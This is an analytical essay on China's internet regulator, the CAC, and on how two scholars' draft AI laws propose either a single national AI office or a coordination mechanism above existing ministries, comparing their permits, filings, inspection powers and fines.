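# The Cyberspace Administration of China as a model for a national AI regulator in Chinese draft AI laws

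## The CAC and its coordinating role in internet governance

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the party and state body that leads the regulation of the internet, data and online content in China. Many ministries also regulate this field, and three national laws task the CAC with coordinating some or all of their work. China has no general law on artificial intelligence, but two groups of Chinese scholars have each drafted one as a suggestion to lawmakers. A team under Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institute, published its first version in August 2023. Zhang Linghan and six co-drafters published another in March 2024. Both groups had to decide whether one body should oversee a technology that every industry uses or each ministry should supervise it in its own field, a question the internet had already raised. The CASS team proposed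 a single lead agency, while the 2024 group proposed a coordination mechanism above the existing departments. Neither group names the CAC as its model in the translated texts, so readers can only infer its influence from the wording and from the earlier history of internet regulation.

### How a bill becomes law, and where scholars come in

A Chinese law usually starts as an entry in a plan. The State Council (China's cabinet) and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), which legislates between the NPC's yearly sessions, each list the bills they mean to take up. Official drafters write a text, the Standing Committee reviews it in two or three rounds with time for public comment, and then either the Standing Committee or the full NPC votes. According to NPC Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China*, the country's general privacy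 statute was a second-category bill in the Standing Committee's five-year plan for the term that began in 2008 and a first-category bill in the plan for the 2018 term, and it was listed in each annual plan from 2019 to 2021. The Standing Committee adopted it on 20 August 2021, ten months after the official draft appeared.

Scholars' drafts are unofficial bills written outside this sequence. They have no legal force, although a government office may have requested them. In *Forum*, a 2023 collection of comments on the CASS text, Webster and Zhou note that such drafts sometimes feed directly into the official bill and that sometimes the whole effort stalls.

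Work on the privacy law stalled. In 2003 the State Council's Informatization Office commissioned a study from a CASS team under the legal scholar Zhou Hanhua (not the Zhou Hui of the AI draft), and the team finished a bill in 2005. A privacy lawyer's blog reproduced the *People's Daily* report on the bill under the heading *China introduces privacy law* (2005), although no such law passed until 2021. Zhou Hanhua gave two reasons for the delay in an interview, DigiChina's *Top Scholar Zhou Hanhua Illuminates 15+ Years of History* (2021). A government restructuring in 2008 moved the work to a bureau inside a ministry, where it had less impetus, and before 2010 cloud computing and big data had not yet caused the intrusions that later made people want a law. The draft never reached the NPC, according to DigiChina's *China’s Draft Privacy Law Both Builds On and Complicates Its Data Governance*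 (2020). When lawmakers returned to the subject, technology and law had changed so much that little of the 2005 text is visible in the 2021 statute, according to Webster and Zhou.

The draft's text had less influence than its chief author, Zhou Hanhua, who also took part in the later drafting. He told DigiChina that the official draft embodied an idea he had published in 2018, that a privacy law should give companies reasons of their own to protect data. The clauses of a scholars' draft are therefore weak evidence of what a later law will contain, and the people who write it may have more influence than its wording. Scholars have still kept writing such bills. *Personal Information Protection Law (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (Zhang and Ge, 2019) offered another privacy bill from Renmin University, also as a reference for legislators.

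### Origins and legal status of the CAC

Before the CAC existed, 15 ministries and agencies had overlapping duties for cyberspace, according to *Nationale Sicherheit 2.0*, an early study of the agency by the Berlin institute MERICS. A Chinese phrase for such overlapping authority is "nine dragons governing water" (九龙治水), and Xi Jinping once compared the situation to a sea under the rule of nine dragons.

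The CAC grew out of the propaganda system. The legal scholar Jamie Horsley traces its history in DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022). In May 2011 the State Council's General Office set up a State Internet Information Office inside the State Council Information Office, the name that the Communist Party's External Propaganda Office used in government. The new office was meant to unify several agencies' efforts to clean up the internet, manage online news and punish websites. In February 2014 a new party leading group for cybersecurity and informatization (the spread of digital technology through government and the economy) met for the first time, chaired by Xi. One senior propaganda official ran both that group's office and the State Internet Information Office. That August the State Council authorised a "re-organized" office to manage online content and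 enforce the rules on it. The office kept its Chinese name but became the Cyberspace Administration of China in official English. *Cyber China* (Creemers, 2017) describes a thorough reconfiguration of internet governance in these first two years of Xi's rule, which produced a centralised framework.

In March 2018 the party upgraded the leading group to a Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. A State Council notice described the CAC as "a single institution with two nameplates" and listed it among the bodies directly under the party's Central Committee. Under one nameplate it serves as the commission's office, and under the other it regulates companies. Horsley finds that the statutes also treat the CAC as separate from the State Council's departments, since they refer to the CAC and "State Council departments", never to the CAC and "other" State Council departments.

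No ministry has the CAC's position as the office of Xi's commission. In an interview with Kuo (2023), *In a League of Its Own*, Rogier Creemers of Leiden University says the CAC supplies the commission with information and carries out its decisions, which gives it a direct line to the top leadership. The heads of the important party and state bodies, the central bank and the military sit on the commission. Creemers adds that authority from the Central Committee gives the CAC more political clout than "mere" state ministries. The CAC also has direct authority over the national computer emergency team and the committee that writes cybersecurity standards, and it oversees a fund that takes "golden shares" (small stakes with special rights) in large digital companies.

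Unlike an ordinary agency, the CAC had not published its budget or a document setting out its duties, structure and staff as of 2022, according to Horsley. Nor had it published the annual report on open government information required of administrative agencies. It is unclear whether a company can sue the CAC. Horsley found no case against the central body. A court held in 2019 that its Harbin counterpart was not an administrative organ open to lawsuits, but the Shanghai counterpart appeared as a defendant in 2020 and apparently did not contest its status. All this makes the CAC an awkward model for a new regulator. Its rank comes from the party, and lawmakers could not give that rank to a new state agency by copying a clause from a statute.

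### The coordination clauses in three laws

The clauses are short and assign tasks to the "national cyberspace affairs departments" (国家网信部门) without naming the CAC. Horsley says readers generally take this term to mean the CAC and, where appropriate, its local branches.

The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, was the first law to give the CAC its coordinating role. In CSET's translation of the amended law, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), the cyberspace departments are responsible for "overall coordination of cybersecurity work" and the related supervision. The telecommunications regulator, the police and other agencies also supervise cybersecurity "within the scope of their respective duties". The Chinese verb for the CAC's role is 统筹协调, to plan and coordinate across a whole field, and it was already in Article 8 of the original law, the *中华人民共和国网络安全法*.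 That clause became Article 9 on 1 January 2026, when an amendment took effect that inserted a new Article 3 on party leadership, whose text appears in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*.

Article 60 of the Personal Information Protection Law follows the same pattern. In DigiChina's *Translation*, the CAC is responsible for "comprehensive planning and coordination of personal information protection work", while State Council departments supervise "within their respective scope of duties and responsibilities". The article's third paragraph refers to all these bodies, including local offices, collectively as departments fulfilling personal information protection duties and responsibilities.

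Any department covered by the collective name may question people, copy records, inspect premises and order corrections. Those at provincial level or above may fine a company up to 50 million yuan, or 5% of annual revenue, for serious violations. Article 62 lists the work that the CAC coordinates, including special rules on facial recognition and artificial intelligence, but does not give the CAC power to overrule a ministry.

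The CAC has less authority under the Data Security Law, also from 2021. Article 5, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), makes "the central leading institution for national security" responsible for "policy-making, deliberation, and coordination" and for establishing a national coordination mechanism for data security. Under Article 6, the departments for industry, telecommunications, transport, finance, natural resources, health, education and technology supervise data security in their own fields, as do the police and state security authorities. The CAC coordinates only "network data security". The national mechanism, not the CAC, is responsible for the catalogues of important data, which determine what companies must guard most closely.

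The difference may be related to who drafted each law, though three laws are too few to prove much. The CAC's party office was a principal drafter of the privacy law and, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, of the 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law. For the Data Security Law, NPC Observer's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* lists one principal drafter, the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission.

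If the CAC and the police both claim a case, or give a company opposite orders, the coordination articles provide no procedure or deadline for resolving the conflict and name no body to decide it. The closest provision is Article 15 of the Cybersecurity Law, which requires a department that receives a report outside its responsibilities to pass it to the department with authority. This helps only when the departments agree on which one has authority. The Data Security Law at least provides a higher forum in the national security body.

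In practice, the party probably settles disputes between regulators. The Cybersecurity Review Measures, issued by the CAC and other authorities, give the party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission final approval in security reviews. However, this is one procedure among many, and Horsley found no report of the commission ever meeting. The laws' vagueness seems deliberate. According to *China's Cybersecurity Law One Year On*, they contain broad principles in order to accommodate competing regulators.

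### The role in practice

The CAC's most common tool is rule-making. Since 2017 it has issued departmental rules, alone or with ministries, often after a 30-day comment period. Creemers told Kuo that the CAC has interpreted its power over online content to cover AI recommendation and generation.

The security review is a much stronger power. On 2 July 2021 the CAC opened its first one, against the ride-hailing company DiDi, two days after DiDi had raised US$4.4 billion on the New York stock market. It suspended new registrations and soon ordered app stores to remove DiDi's apps. The rules then in force covered purchases of products and services that might endanger cybersecurity, and a share sale did not obviously fit them. Eight days after opening the review, the CAC published a draft revision that would require a review before certain foreign listings. It issued the draft alone, although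 it had written the original measures with other regulators. Reviews normally take 45 days, or up to three and a half months in contested cases, but this one took more than a year. The CAC fined DiDi US$1.2 billion and withheld its decision on national security grounds. Horsley, who reconstructs the case, suspects that politics mattered more than data security. The CAC acted before it wrote the clearer legal basis, and its duty to coordinate does not by itself explain how it could do so.

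The CAC can also summon a company's managers to a talk, which takes far fewer resources than formal enforcement. The Data Security Law (Article 44) and the privacy law (Article 64) give this power to every competent department that sees a fairly large risk, not only the CAC. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2021) links the reliance on such soft measures to thin staffing among the national and local regulators that enforce the privacy law. The CAC also runs campaigns. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, describes one from November 2018, when the CAC called on the major social media platforms to eliminate accounts that spread misinformation, pornography or illegal advertising.

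Local CAC offices handle most day-to-day enforcement. The central CAC mainly sets rules and decides the largest cases, Creemers told Kuo, and the local offices vary in competence, with some of the strongest in technology hubs such as Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (2026), a news report on the amended Cybersecurity Law, describes a typical case. A Beijing company's app was recording which programs its users installed and removed, even when nobody was using the app. The cyberspace authorities found violations of both the Cybersecurity Law and the privacy law, and warned and fined the company.

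The Shanghai lawyer Xia Hailong argues in Quartz's *How did China's top internet regulator become so powerful* that neither the United States nor the European Union has a single department comparable to the CAC. That is a fair description of the CAC's concentrated power over online content, but in other areas it had to compete with other agencies for authority. The Lowy Institute notes that in its early years it struggled to rein in agencies with more resources, among them the Central Propaganda Department and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Creemers describes years of turf conflict with the police ministry over data protection, during which few regulations passed. The two laws of 2021 were partly an attempt to clarify who does what.

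They did not unify enforcement. The privacy lawyer Mingli Shi, a contributor to the collection from Webster and Zhou, found that supervision was still fragmented in 2023 among the police, the market regulator (the State Administration for Market Regulation), the industry ministry and various sector regulators, despite the CAC's mandate to coordinate them. Each acts within its own remit. The police, for instance, run yearly operations against telecommunications fraud that exploits personal data, and the market regulator acts on behalf of consumers. The US-China Business Council had already objected, in its comments on the official draft of the Personal Information Protection Law, *美中贸易全国委员会关于《中华人民共和国个人信息保护法（草案）》的反馈意见*, that shared enforcement left jurisdiction vague and would burden companies needlessly.

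The obvious alternative was a separate data protection agency. The European Union requires independent data protection authorities, and in 2020 South Korea moved the privacy work of its interior ministry and its communications commission into a single commission. According to Shi, Zhou Hanhua advocated a new agency for personal data in China while the privacy law was being made. Shi links the proposal to the worry about nine dragons but does not explain Zhou's reasoning. Zhou's own remarks to DigiChina in June 2021 were milder. He called the CAC the lead agency, credited the police, the market regulator and the CAC with good results, and asked for more resources, more professional staff and standard procedures. He also admitted that Chinese law enforcement suffers from inaction as well as abuse of power. A specialised agency might help with inaction, since a body with only one task cannot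 leave it to another agency, but it would do less about abuse.

Lawmakers kept the CAC and the ministries. Shi, writing about AI just after the CASS team had proposed a National AI Office, doubts that a new agency would be enough. The law would also have to give it concrete powers to investigate and punish, and reduce the powers of the departments already in the field.

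## The CASS model law: one national AI office

Version 1.0 of the CASS model law came out of a research project on how China reviews and regulates the ethics of AI. It would create a National AI Office (国家人工智能办公室) with the power to license the riskiest AI, write rules, investigate companies and fine them. Article 12 makes the office "the governing body responsible for AI development and management" in DigiChina's translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), which the AI safety consultancy Concordia AI organised. Other government departments and the relevant military departments would have to cooperate closely and do their own parts of the work. Provinces and large cities would have their own AI authorities.

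Article 12 puts one office in charge of both promoting and regulating AI, but nearly all of the office's detailed powers concern regulation. The chapter on support for computing power, data and training assigns tasks to "the State", local governments and universities, not the office. The text also leaves open whether the office would belong to the State Council or the party, what rank it would have and who would appoint its head. These are serious gaps because the CAC's influence over the ministries comes largely from its place in the party.

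The name National AI Office appears only in Article 12. Elsewhere the Chinese text mostly uses "national AI competent authority" (国家人工智能主管机关). Lawmakers could therefore give the same powers to an existing body, such as the CAC, by rewriting one sentence.

### Permits, filings and penalties

The office's strongest power is over the negative list, which covers AI products and services that need a permit. A company would need the permit before developing or offering anything on the list. For everything else, a provider would only file information with the authority. Under Article 23, the office leads the drafting of the list and updates it regularly. It must weigh how important the AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm would follow if someone attacked it, tampered with it or used it illegally. The Data Security Law grades data by almost the same test. Version 1.0 does not include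 a list or identify the departments that would help write one, so readers cannot tell from the text how much of the industry would need permits.

Only a legal person established in China and headed by a Chinese citizen could apply. It would need specialist staff for quality, safety, human supervision and compliance, as well as an ethics review system, an emergency plan and suitable premises and funds. Under Article 27, the office has 10 working days for a first check, when it may ask for missing documents, and must decide within 45 days of accepting the application. The head of the office can approve a further 10 days, and the office must then tell the applicant why. Since the 45 days include the first check, a complete application should take 55 days at most. If the office refuses an application, it must do so in writing and give reasons.

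Each permit covers a set period and scope. The company must apply again if technical improvements, a new use or a new group of users change the risks. This could be a heavy burden for developers who update their models often. After a major security incident, or repeated incidents or penalties, the office may suspend the permit and order corrections. It may revoke the permit if the company fails to make the corrections or if a further incident or penalty follows.

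Filing is much less demanding. A provider outside the negative list submits its details, the type of algorithm and a safety self-assessment within 10 working days of launching a product or service. If the documents are complete, the authority has 30 working days to issue a filing number.

Article 51 lists the office's general functions, which are to make rules and guidance, organise standards, monitor and audit AI technology, run systems for risk warnings and emergencies, handle complaints and investigate violations. If the office finds a significant risk or a security incident, it can summon the company under Article 54 and require it to fix the problem, explain itself or pay for an outside audit. To reduce the burden on companies, the office also draws up a list of minor violations that it will not punish (Article 55) and sets up a regulatory sandbox (Article 56), in which companies test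 AI under supervision with reduced obligations and liability.

For ordinary violations the office can issue warnings, confiscate illegal gains and suspend a service, and it can fine companies that refuse to make corrections up to one million yuan. In serious cases the maximum rises to 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue, and the office can also fine the managers responsible up to one million yuan. It cannot cancel a licence that another regulator issued and must notify that regulator instead. The penalty articles also contain mistakes that show how early the draft was. For example, Article 63 treats operating without a permit as a violation of Article 32, but the permit requirement is in Article 24 and Article 32 concerns questions from the public.

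Article 70 might give the office some authority over other parts of the state. If a state body fails to perform its duties under the law, either its superior body or the office can order it to make corrections. The scope of this power is unclear because the article's heading and text use different words for those duties. The Chinese heading refers to state bodies that do not carry out their functions (履职), which would include a ministry that neglects its supervision of AI. The text refers to obligations (义务), the word that the draft uses for the duties of AI developers and providers. On that narrower reading, the office could order corrections from a ministry that ran an unsafe AI system but could not tell it how to regulate its industry.

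AI that may affect national security must pass a security review "in accordance with relevant national regulations" (Article 52), and Article 40 likewise leaves ethics review to national regulations. In the collection from Webster and Zhou, Jason Zhou finds it unclear how the draft's negative list would relate to the Ministry of Science and Technology's ethics reviews. The office's role in security reviews is also unclear. Article 53 requires it to set deadlines for these reviews, as well as for permits and filings, and to reply to applicants in time. This could mean that the office conducts the security reviews or only that it keeps them on schedule.

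### Comparing the office with the CAC

Version 1.0 does not mention the CAC, so any likeness has to be inferred from the office's name and powers and the draft's wording. The name fits the pattern of the CAC's Chinese name, 国家互联网信息办公室 (State Internet Information Office), but "office" is a common title for Chinese government bodies.

The filing system is much better evidence. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) places an algorithm registry at the centre of the CAC's approach to AI. The CAC's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms already contained the 10-day and 30-day periods and the duty to display a filing number. Article 44 of the CASS text even calls for the content that providers propose to publish in their "algorithm filing", a phrase that fits the CAC's registry better than a new system for all AI. The drafters very probably started from the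 CAC's rules here.

The power to summon is weaker evidence of the CAC's influence, because other authorities have it too. Article 54 of the model law closely follows Article 64 of the Personal Information Protection Law, including the provision for an outside audit. State security authorities can also summon managers who neglect precautions against spying.

Much else in the draft seems to come from the privacy law. That law has all the enforcing departments handle complaints and investigate violations, and it has the CAC coordinate the writing of detailed rules and standards. Article 51 of the CASS text gives all of this work, which the CAC shares with the ministries, to the office alone. The draft's fines are the same as the privacy law's except for the maximum, which is 5% of revenue in the privacy law.

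The wording of the authority clause closely matches the Counter-Espionage Law, not the laws that give the CAC its coordinating role. Version 1.0 never uses those laws' phrase for that role, 统筹协调 (to plan and coordinate). Article 12 instead makes the office the 主管机关, the competent authority in charge of a field. The Counter-Espionage Law gives state security authorities the same title, in Article 3 of the original *中华人民共和国反间谍法* (2014) and Article 6 of the 2023 revision. Under the next sentence of both the law and the CASS draft, other departments and the military act according to their division of responsibilities, cooperate closely (密切配合), strengthen coordination (加强协调) and do the relevant work in accordance with the law. From the words for "and the relevant military departments" to the end of the sentence, all 29 Chinese characters are identical. The 2014 text is slightly closer to the draft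 because it also has the word "other" (其他) before "relevant departments", a word the revision dropped.

The drafters may simply have copied a convenient formula, which other laws may also contain, so the wording does not show that the CASS team saw AI as a matter for the security services. But they chose a clause under which one authority leads and the rest assist, when the cybersecurity and privacy laws had a clause for a coordinator that they could have used. The revised Counter-Espionage Law provides for both, with a separate mechanism in Article 5 to plan and coordinate major matters and a competent authority in Article 6. Version 1.0 has no such mechanism, and nothing in Article 12 would settle a dispute between the office and a ministry.

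### Zhou Hui's case for one authority

According to Webster and Zhou, the explanatory note to version 1.0 calls the draft a reference for legislative work and presents the negative list as a way to balance development and safety. Neither point concerns the CAC. Zhou Hui gave a fuller reason for a single authority in May 2024, in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024) ("An AI Law: Necessity and Feasibility"), a set of short essays by Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues. Zhou Hui lists six innovations that an AI law should contain, the first of which is to name a competent authority and set out its duties more systematically. This would treat AI governance as a higher-level question and avoid duplicate supervision by many bodies, which Zhou Hui calls the predicament of "nine dragons governing water".

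Zhou also argues that the existing rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI have too low a legal rank, which limits their scope and the measures available to regulators. Zhou does not mention that the CAC issued those rules, some of them jointly with ministries. The argument supports a national law more directly than it supports a new office, since a law could also have raised the rank of the CAC's rules.

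In the same set of essays, Han Xuzhi of the East China University of Political Science and Law gives a better reason to look beyond the CAC. Han writes that the CAC's rules cover only AI services because its functions are limited, while an AI law must also deal with products such as self-driving cars and surgical robots. The CASS negative list covers both services and products. However, Han does not argue for a new regulator, and cars and medical devices already have their own.

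Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, another of the essayists, reports that companies commonly find overlap between the evaluation of large models and ethics review. This duplication supports Zhou's diagnosis, but version 1.0 would have left it in place, because safety evaluation and ethics review both remain under existing national rules (Articles 39 and 40). Cheng wants the law to establish a unified system of evaluation and review and to specify which bodies are responsible. On how regulators should be organised more broadly, Cheng asks lawmakers only to leave room for later reform. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径*, likewise count the lack of a clear regulator among five faults in China's current legislation. They propose sharing oversight among central authorities, local authorities and other parties. So scholars who agree with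 Zhou that responsibility is unclear do not necessarily want to give it to one office.

### The authority in later versions

The team revised the text twice in eight months. Wang and colleagues date version 1.0 to 15 August 2023, version 1.1 to 7 September and version 2.0 to 16 April 2024. The law firm Akin's summary of the September text, *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023), mentions safety issues and the distribution of responsibilities, but no change to the lead authority. CASS and the Internet Society of China presented version 2.0 at a conference with several universities, and Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) reported new detail on open-source AI and intellectual property.

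Version 2.0 kept a single authority, which Zhou's essay calls the "national AI competent authority" rather than the National AI Office. Its duties now included reports on AI development and governance, and it would set up a committee of ethics experts to study ethical questions and guide ethics reviews. Version 1.0 had left such work to other rules. Zhou adds that the governance chapter could also provide for joint supervision, but does not explain how the authority would share it with ministries.

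The same version reduced the authority's paperwork. According to the drafters' summary in *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024), licensing and registration still depended on the negative list, which covered the riskiest AI. Zhou explains that providers outside the list would have to file only if they reached a certain number of users. Smaller providers, and developers who offered nothing to users, would not have to. The draft also proposed special AI zones whose cities would have more freedom to govern the technology themselves.

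Wang and four colleagues write that the national authority is meant to "coordinate regulation" and avoid fragmentation. All five appear to be among the 30 people whom Zhou, Cao and colleagues list as creators of the next version in *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, so this is close to an insider's account. Their description doesn't mention the CAC, but the word "coordinate" is closer to the CAC's role than the Chinese wording of Article 12 is, and some of the drafters may have seen less difference between leading and coordinating than the statutes suggest.

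The team released version 3.0 on 29 March 2025 at a forum of the China Law Society's research association for internet and information law. The *Legal Daily* report, *智能向善的新解法* (2025), describes a mechanism for assessing and adjusting policy and new provisions that build ethics into every stage of a technology's life. The drafters' summary still includes licensing that varies with risk, so some body would still have to grant the permits.

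### Objections to a new office

The commentators in Webster and Zhou were responding to version 1.0. Mingli Shi's doubts about a new agency suggest that the National AI Office would need concrete powers of its own, and that the bodies already in the field would have to give up some authority. Otherwise, Shi adds, the office might also struggle to get other agencies to work together.

Version 1.0 meets much of the first condition. The office could investigate violations, summon companies, suspend their services and fine them. But no article lets its staff enter premises, copy records or question witnesses, powers that the privacy law gives every enforcing department. Without them, investigators depend heavily on what a company chooses to hand over.

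The draft does not meet Shi's second condition. Article 12 leaves other departments with their existing responsibilities, and no other article transfers a power from them to the office. The health authorities could still regulate a hospital's diagnostic software even if it also needed a permit from the office, so the office might just be one more regulator. Zhou's 2024 essay does not solve this problem, because it describes the authority's work without specifying what the ministries would stop doing.

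Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, similarly thinks the draft's filings and security assessments may overlap with those in data protection law, which would complicate compliance for companies. Dorwart also thinks several bodies might share enforcement, including the CAC and the newly formed National Data Bureau.

Qiheng Chen questions whether it is possible to draw the office's boundaries. Existing regulators already have authority over issues that AI raises, such as competition and privacy, and over the industries that use it. Chen argues that before lawmakers can define a dedicated regulator's powers, they need to know which new harms existing laws and regulations cannot address.

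Much of version 1.0 concerns harms that are not new in this sense. Article 14 prohibits subversive or obscene content, monopolistic practices, and violations of privacy and intellectual property, all of which already have regulators. The draft's best answer to Chen is its provisions on foundation models, large general-purpose models that other companies adapt for their own products. Article 43 would require their developers to manage risks to national security and the public, stop serving companies that seriously break the law, and set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise the model's development. Article 50 would require that humans be able to take over any system on the negative list while it runs on its own. A ministry that oversees one industry is badly placed to supervise a model used across industries. This is a good argument for a specialised regulator of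 foundation models, but it could be much smaller than the office in version 1.0, which would have authority over all AI.

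## The 2024 Zhang draft: a coordination mechanism above existing departments

The second scholars' draft has no single lead agency, although commentators often discuss it together with the CASS text. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) would leave AI supervision to the existing ministries, each in its own field, and place a coordination mechanism above them. The seven drafters are the engineer Cheng Ying and legal scholars from six universities. East China University of Political Science and Law published their text on its digital law institute's WeChat account on 16 March 2024.

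The draft is only a suggestion from scholars, as its Chinese subtitle (学者建议稿) shows, but English-language sources can make it look more official. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown University think tank that published the translation, introduces it as a preliminary draft of "China's proposed AI Law". AGORA's database entry, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*, lists it as proposed but not enacted.

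### The mechanism and the departments

Under Article 58, "the State" would establish a mechanism to guide, plan and coordinate national work on developing and managing AI. With the departments, the mechanism would advance national AI strategies, a system for supervising risks, and evaluation services and education. It would also advance detailed rules on ethics review, data labelling, grading, licence registration and the security of critical AI. The draft uses "critical AI" for AI that carries extra duties because of where it is used, whom it affects or how large it is.

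Article 58 does not specify the mechanism's members, chair or secretariat. The mechanism has no power to inspect a company, impose a fine or overrule a ministry. If the ministries agreed on rules there, they would presumably have to issue them in their own names.

Article 59 makes the relevant State Council departments responsible for AI "within their respective areas of responsibility", and leaves the duties of local departments to other national rules. Its collective name for all these bodies is "main oversight departments for AI". The English term suggests a few leading agencies, but a department needs only to supervise AI in its own field to qualify, as the health and transport authorities would. Article 60 lists what each does in its industry or field:

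- write rules for supervising AI there
- educate, guide and supervise companies and users
- organise risk assessments
- investigate violations
- handle complaints

These departments would have stronger investigative powers than the National AI Office in version 1.0 of the CASS text. Article 65 lets them question people, copy contracts and accounts, and inspect sites. With the department head's approval, they can also seize equipment if they have evidence that it was used illegally. Under Article 82, a company that refuses to correct an ordinary violation faces a fine of up to one million yuan. In serious cases, a department at provincial level or above can fine the company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, suspend its business, and temporarily bar the managers responsible from senior posts. Article 93 allows lower penalties, or none, for a company that runs an effective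 compliance system, cooperates and corrects the problem.

Each department can inspect and fine companies on its own, but some tasks in the draft would require the departments to work together. They set the standards for grading AI (Article 61), run a warning system (Article 63) and appoint a committee of experts (Article 68). Providers of critical AI register on one national platform (Article 53), which some department would have to operate. The CAC is an obvious candidate because it already runs the algorithm registry, but the draft does not propose it. A developer that has a major accident must report it to "the main oversight department for AI" (Article 43). The draft leaves the reporting procedure to later rules, so a company could not tell from the law whether to report to its own industry's regulator or a common office.

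### The wording and its sources

Much of this text follows the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL). Article 60 of the draft repeats most of the duties in Article 61 of the PIPL and adds the power to write rules for an industry. The draft's inspection powers and fines follow Articles 63 and 66 of the PIPL, and its collective name for the departments follows the pattern of Article 60 of the PIPL.

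But the draft has no counterpart to that article's opening sentence, which makes the CAC the coordinator. The only national bodies that Article 59 of the draft covers are "State Council departments", a term that does not include the CAC on Horsley's reading of the statutes. Read strictly, the draft therefore would not make the CAC a main oversight department. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this, since the CAC had already issued China's main rules on algorithms and generative AI.

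Article 58 of the draft still includes the coordinating work, in wording close to Article 62 of the privacy law. Under Article 62, the CAC coordinates the departments as they advance a list of tasks, which include detailed rules and standards and a "society-oriented" (社会化) system of services, meaning services that bodies outside the government provide. Article 58 has the mechanism coordinate the main oversight departments in the same way, and its list includes both of these tasks. The mechanism's English name, "overall planning and coordination", also corresponds to 统筹协调, the phrase for the CAC's role in existing laws.

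As an institution, however, the mechanism looks more like the one in the Data Security Law. Both sit above departments that supervise their own fields, and the draft's Article 61 grades AI by nearly the same test that law uses for data. But the data mechanism is backed by the central leading institution for national security. The draft's Article 58 mentions only "the State", so no existing body would have the duty to convene the departments or the rank to settle their disputes.

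The drafters seem to have kept the CAC's coordinating tasks but left out the CAC itself. They followed the surrounding articles of the privacy law so closely that they probably removed the agency's name on purpose. They may not have wanted to exclude the CAC, since lawmakers could still make it the mechanism's secretariat.

### The drafters' reasons

Two months after the draft appeared, most of its drafters contributed to the set of essays on AI legislation by Yang and colleagues, which also includes Zhou Hui's case for a single authority. Cheng Ying comes closest to explaining Article 58, citing a British government white paper which concluded that general-purpose models span too many fields for any one regulator's remit and that central coordination should therefore be stronger.

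Cheng also lists new AI bodies abroad. The European Union had created an AI Office to enforce its AI Act, with independent experts to advise it, and Spain had opened what Cheng calls Europe's first AI regulator. In the United States, an executive order had provided for a White House council to coordinate federal agencies, and the leaders of both parties in the House of Representatives had announced an AI task force. Cheng concludes that a Chinese law should leave room to reform the bodies that coordinate AI development and to try new ways of coordinating regulators.

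The examples do not favour any one design. The European and Spanish bodies supervise companies, so they resemble the CASS proposal more than Article 58. The White House council was closer to a coordination mechanism, and the task force only advised legislators. The examples are better evidence for waiting. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the White House council in January 2025, eight months after Cheng wrote, so a law modelled on the council would have still been in force after that order was gone.

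Waiting could also delay the unified system of evaluation and ethics review that Cheng wants. The draft includes parts of such a system. Article 42 requires a company's risk assessment to cover whether the company has carried out the ethics review, and Article 64 provides for a single national framework for evaluating AI. But neither article identifies the body in charge.

Han Xuzhi, who pointed out the limits of the CAC's functions, was one of the seven drafters. Those limits are a reason not to make the CAC the sole AI regulator, although Han does not draw this conclusion.

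A fourth drafter, Zheng Zhifeng of Southwest University of Political Science and Law, argues that the legal problems of AI depend on its use. Self-driving cars raise questions about liability for accidents, for example, and generative AI about copyright. Zheng therefore wants the AI law to leave room for other laws on market entry and supervision. Cheng also recommends separate legislation on road tests for self-driving cars and on liability for medical AI. This is the best argument in the essays for keeping supervision with the ministries, which know the products and already regulate the industries that use them. It does not resolve the British government's worry about general-purpose models.

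Zhang Linghan argues mainly for a law that can change. *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* ("What Kind of AI Law Does China Need?") (Zhang, 2024) recommends a statute of general principles, with regulation that suits China's stage of development and improves step by step. In the essays, Zhang says the departments should keep revising their grading standards so that very different systems do not face the same rules. Extra duties for critical AI would also allow lighter duties for everyone else. A single agency could do all of this too, so these arguments explain the draft's flexibility better than its lack of a lead agency.

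Two years later Zhang was more doubtful about comprehensive designs. Zhang (2026) writes in *Progressive AI regulation* that effective governance may depend less on "a unified grand design" than on responding to risks as they emerge, and calls China's approach small, fast and targeted. Zhang still sees this approach as a stage on the way to a higher-level AI law. The article does not mention the CAC, but in effect it defends what the CAC and the ministries had done without a new lead agency.

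### One medical product under both drafts

Suppose a company trains a large model, adapts it to read scans and patient records, and sells it to hospitals as a diagnostic aid. The table compares version 1.0 of the CASS text, in DigiChina's translation, with the 2024 draft.

| Step | CASS model law, version 1.0 | 2024 Zhang draft |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The National AI Office leads the drafting of the negative list | "The State" identifies critical AI; the main oversight departments set grading standards |
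| Permit or registration | The office grants a permit if the product is on the list; otherwise the company files | The company registers on a national platform if the product is critical; other laws may require a licence |
| Inspection | The office investigates, but has no express power to enter premises | Any main oversight department can inspect sites and copy records |
| Maximum fine | The office: 50 million yuan or 4% of revenue | A department at provincial level or above: 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover |

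Under the CASS text, the company would deal with one AI authority in addition to the health authorities. Under the 2024 draft, it would first have to find out whether its product was critical AI. Article 50 covers the product if it has a significant impact on patients' lives, if its underlying model passes an unspecified threshold of computing power, parameters and scale of use, or if a hospital connects it to critical information infrastructure, the systems that China protects most closely against attack.

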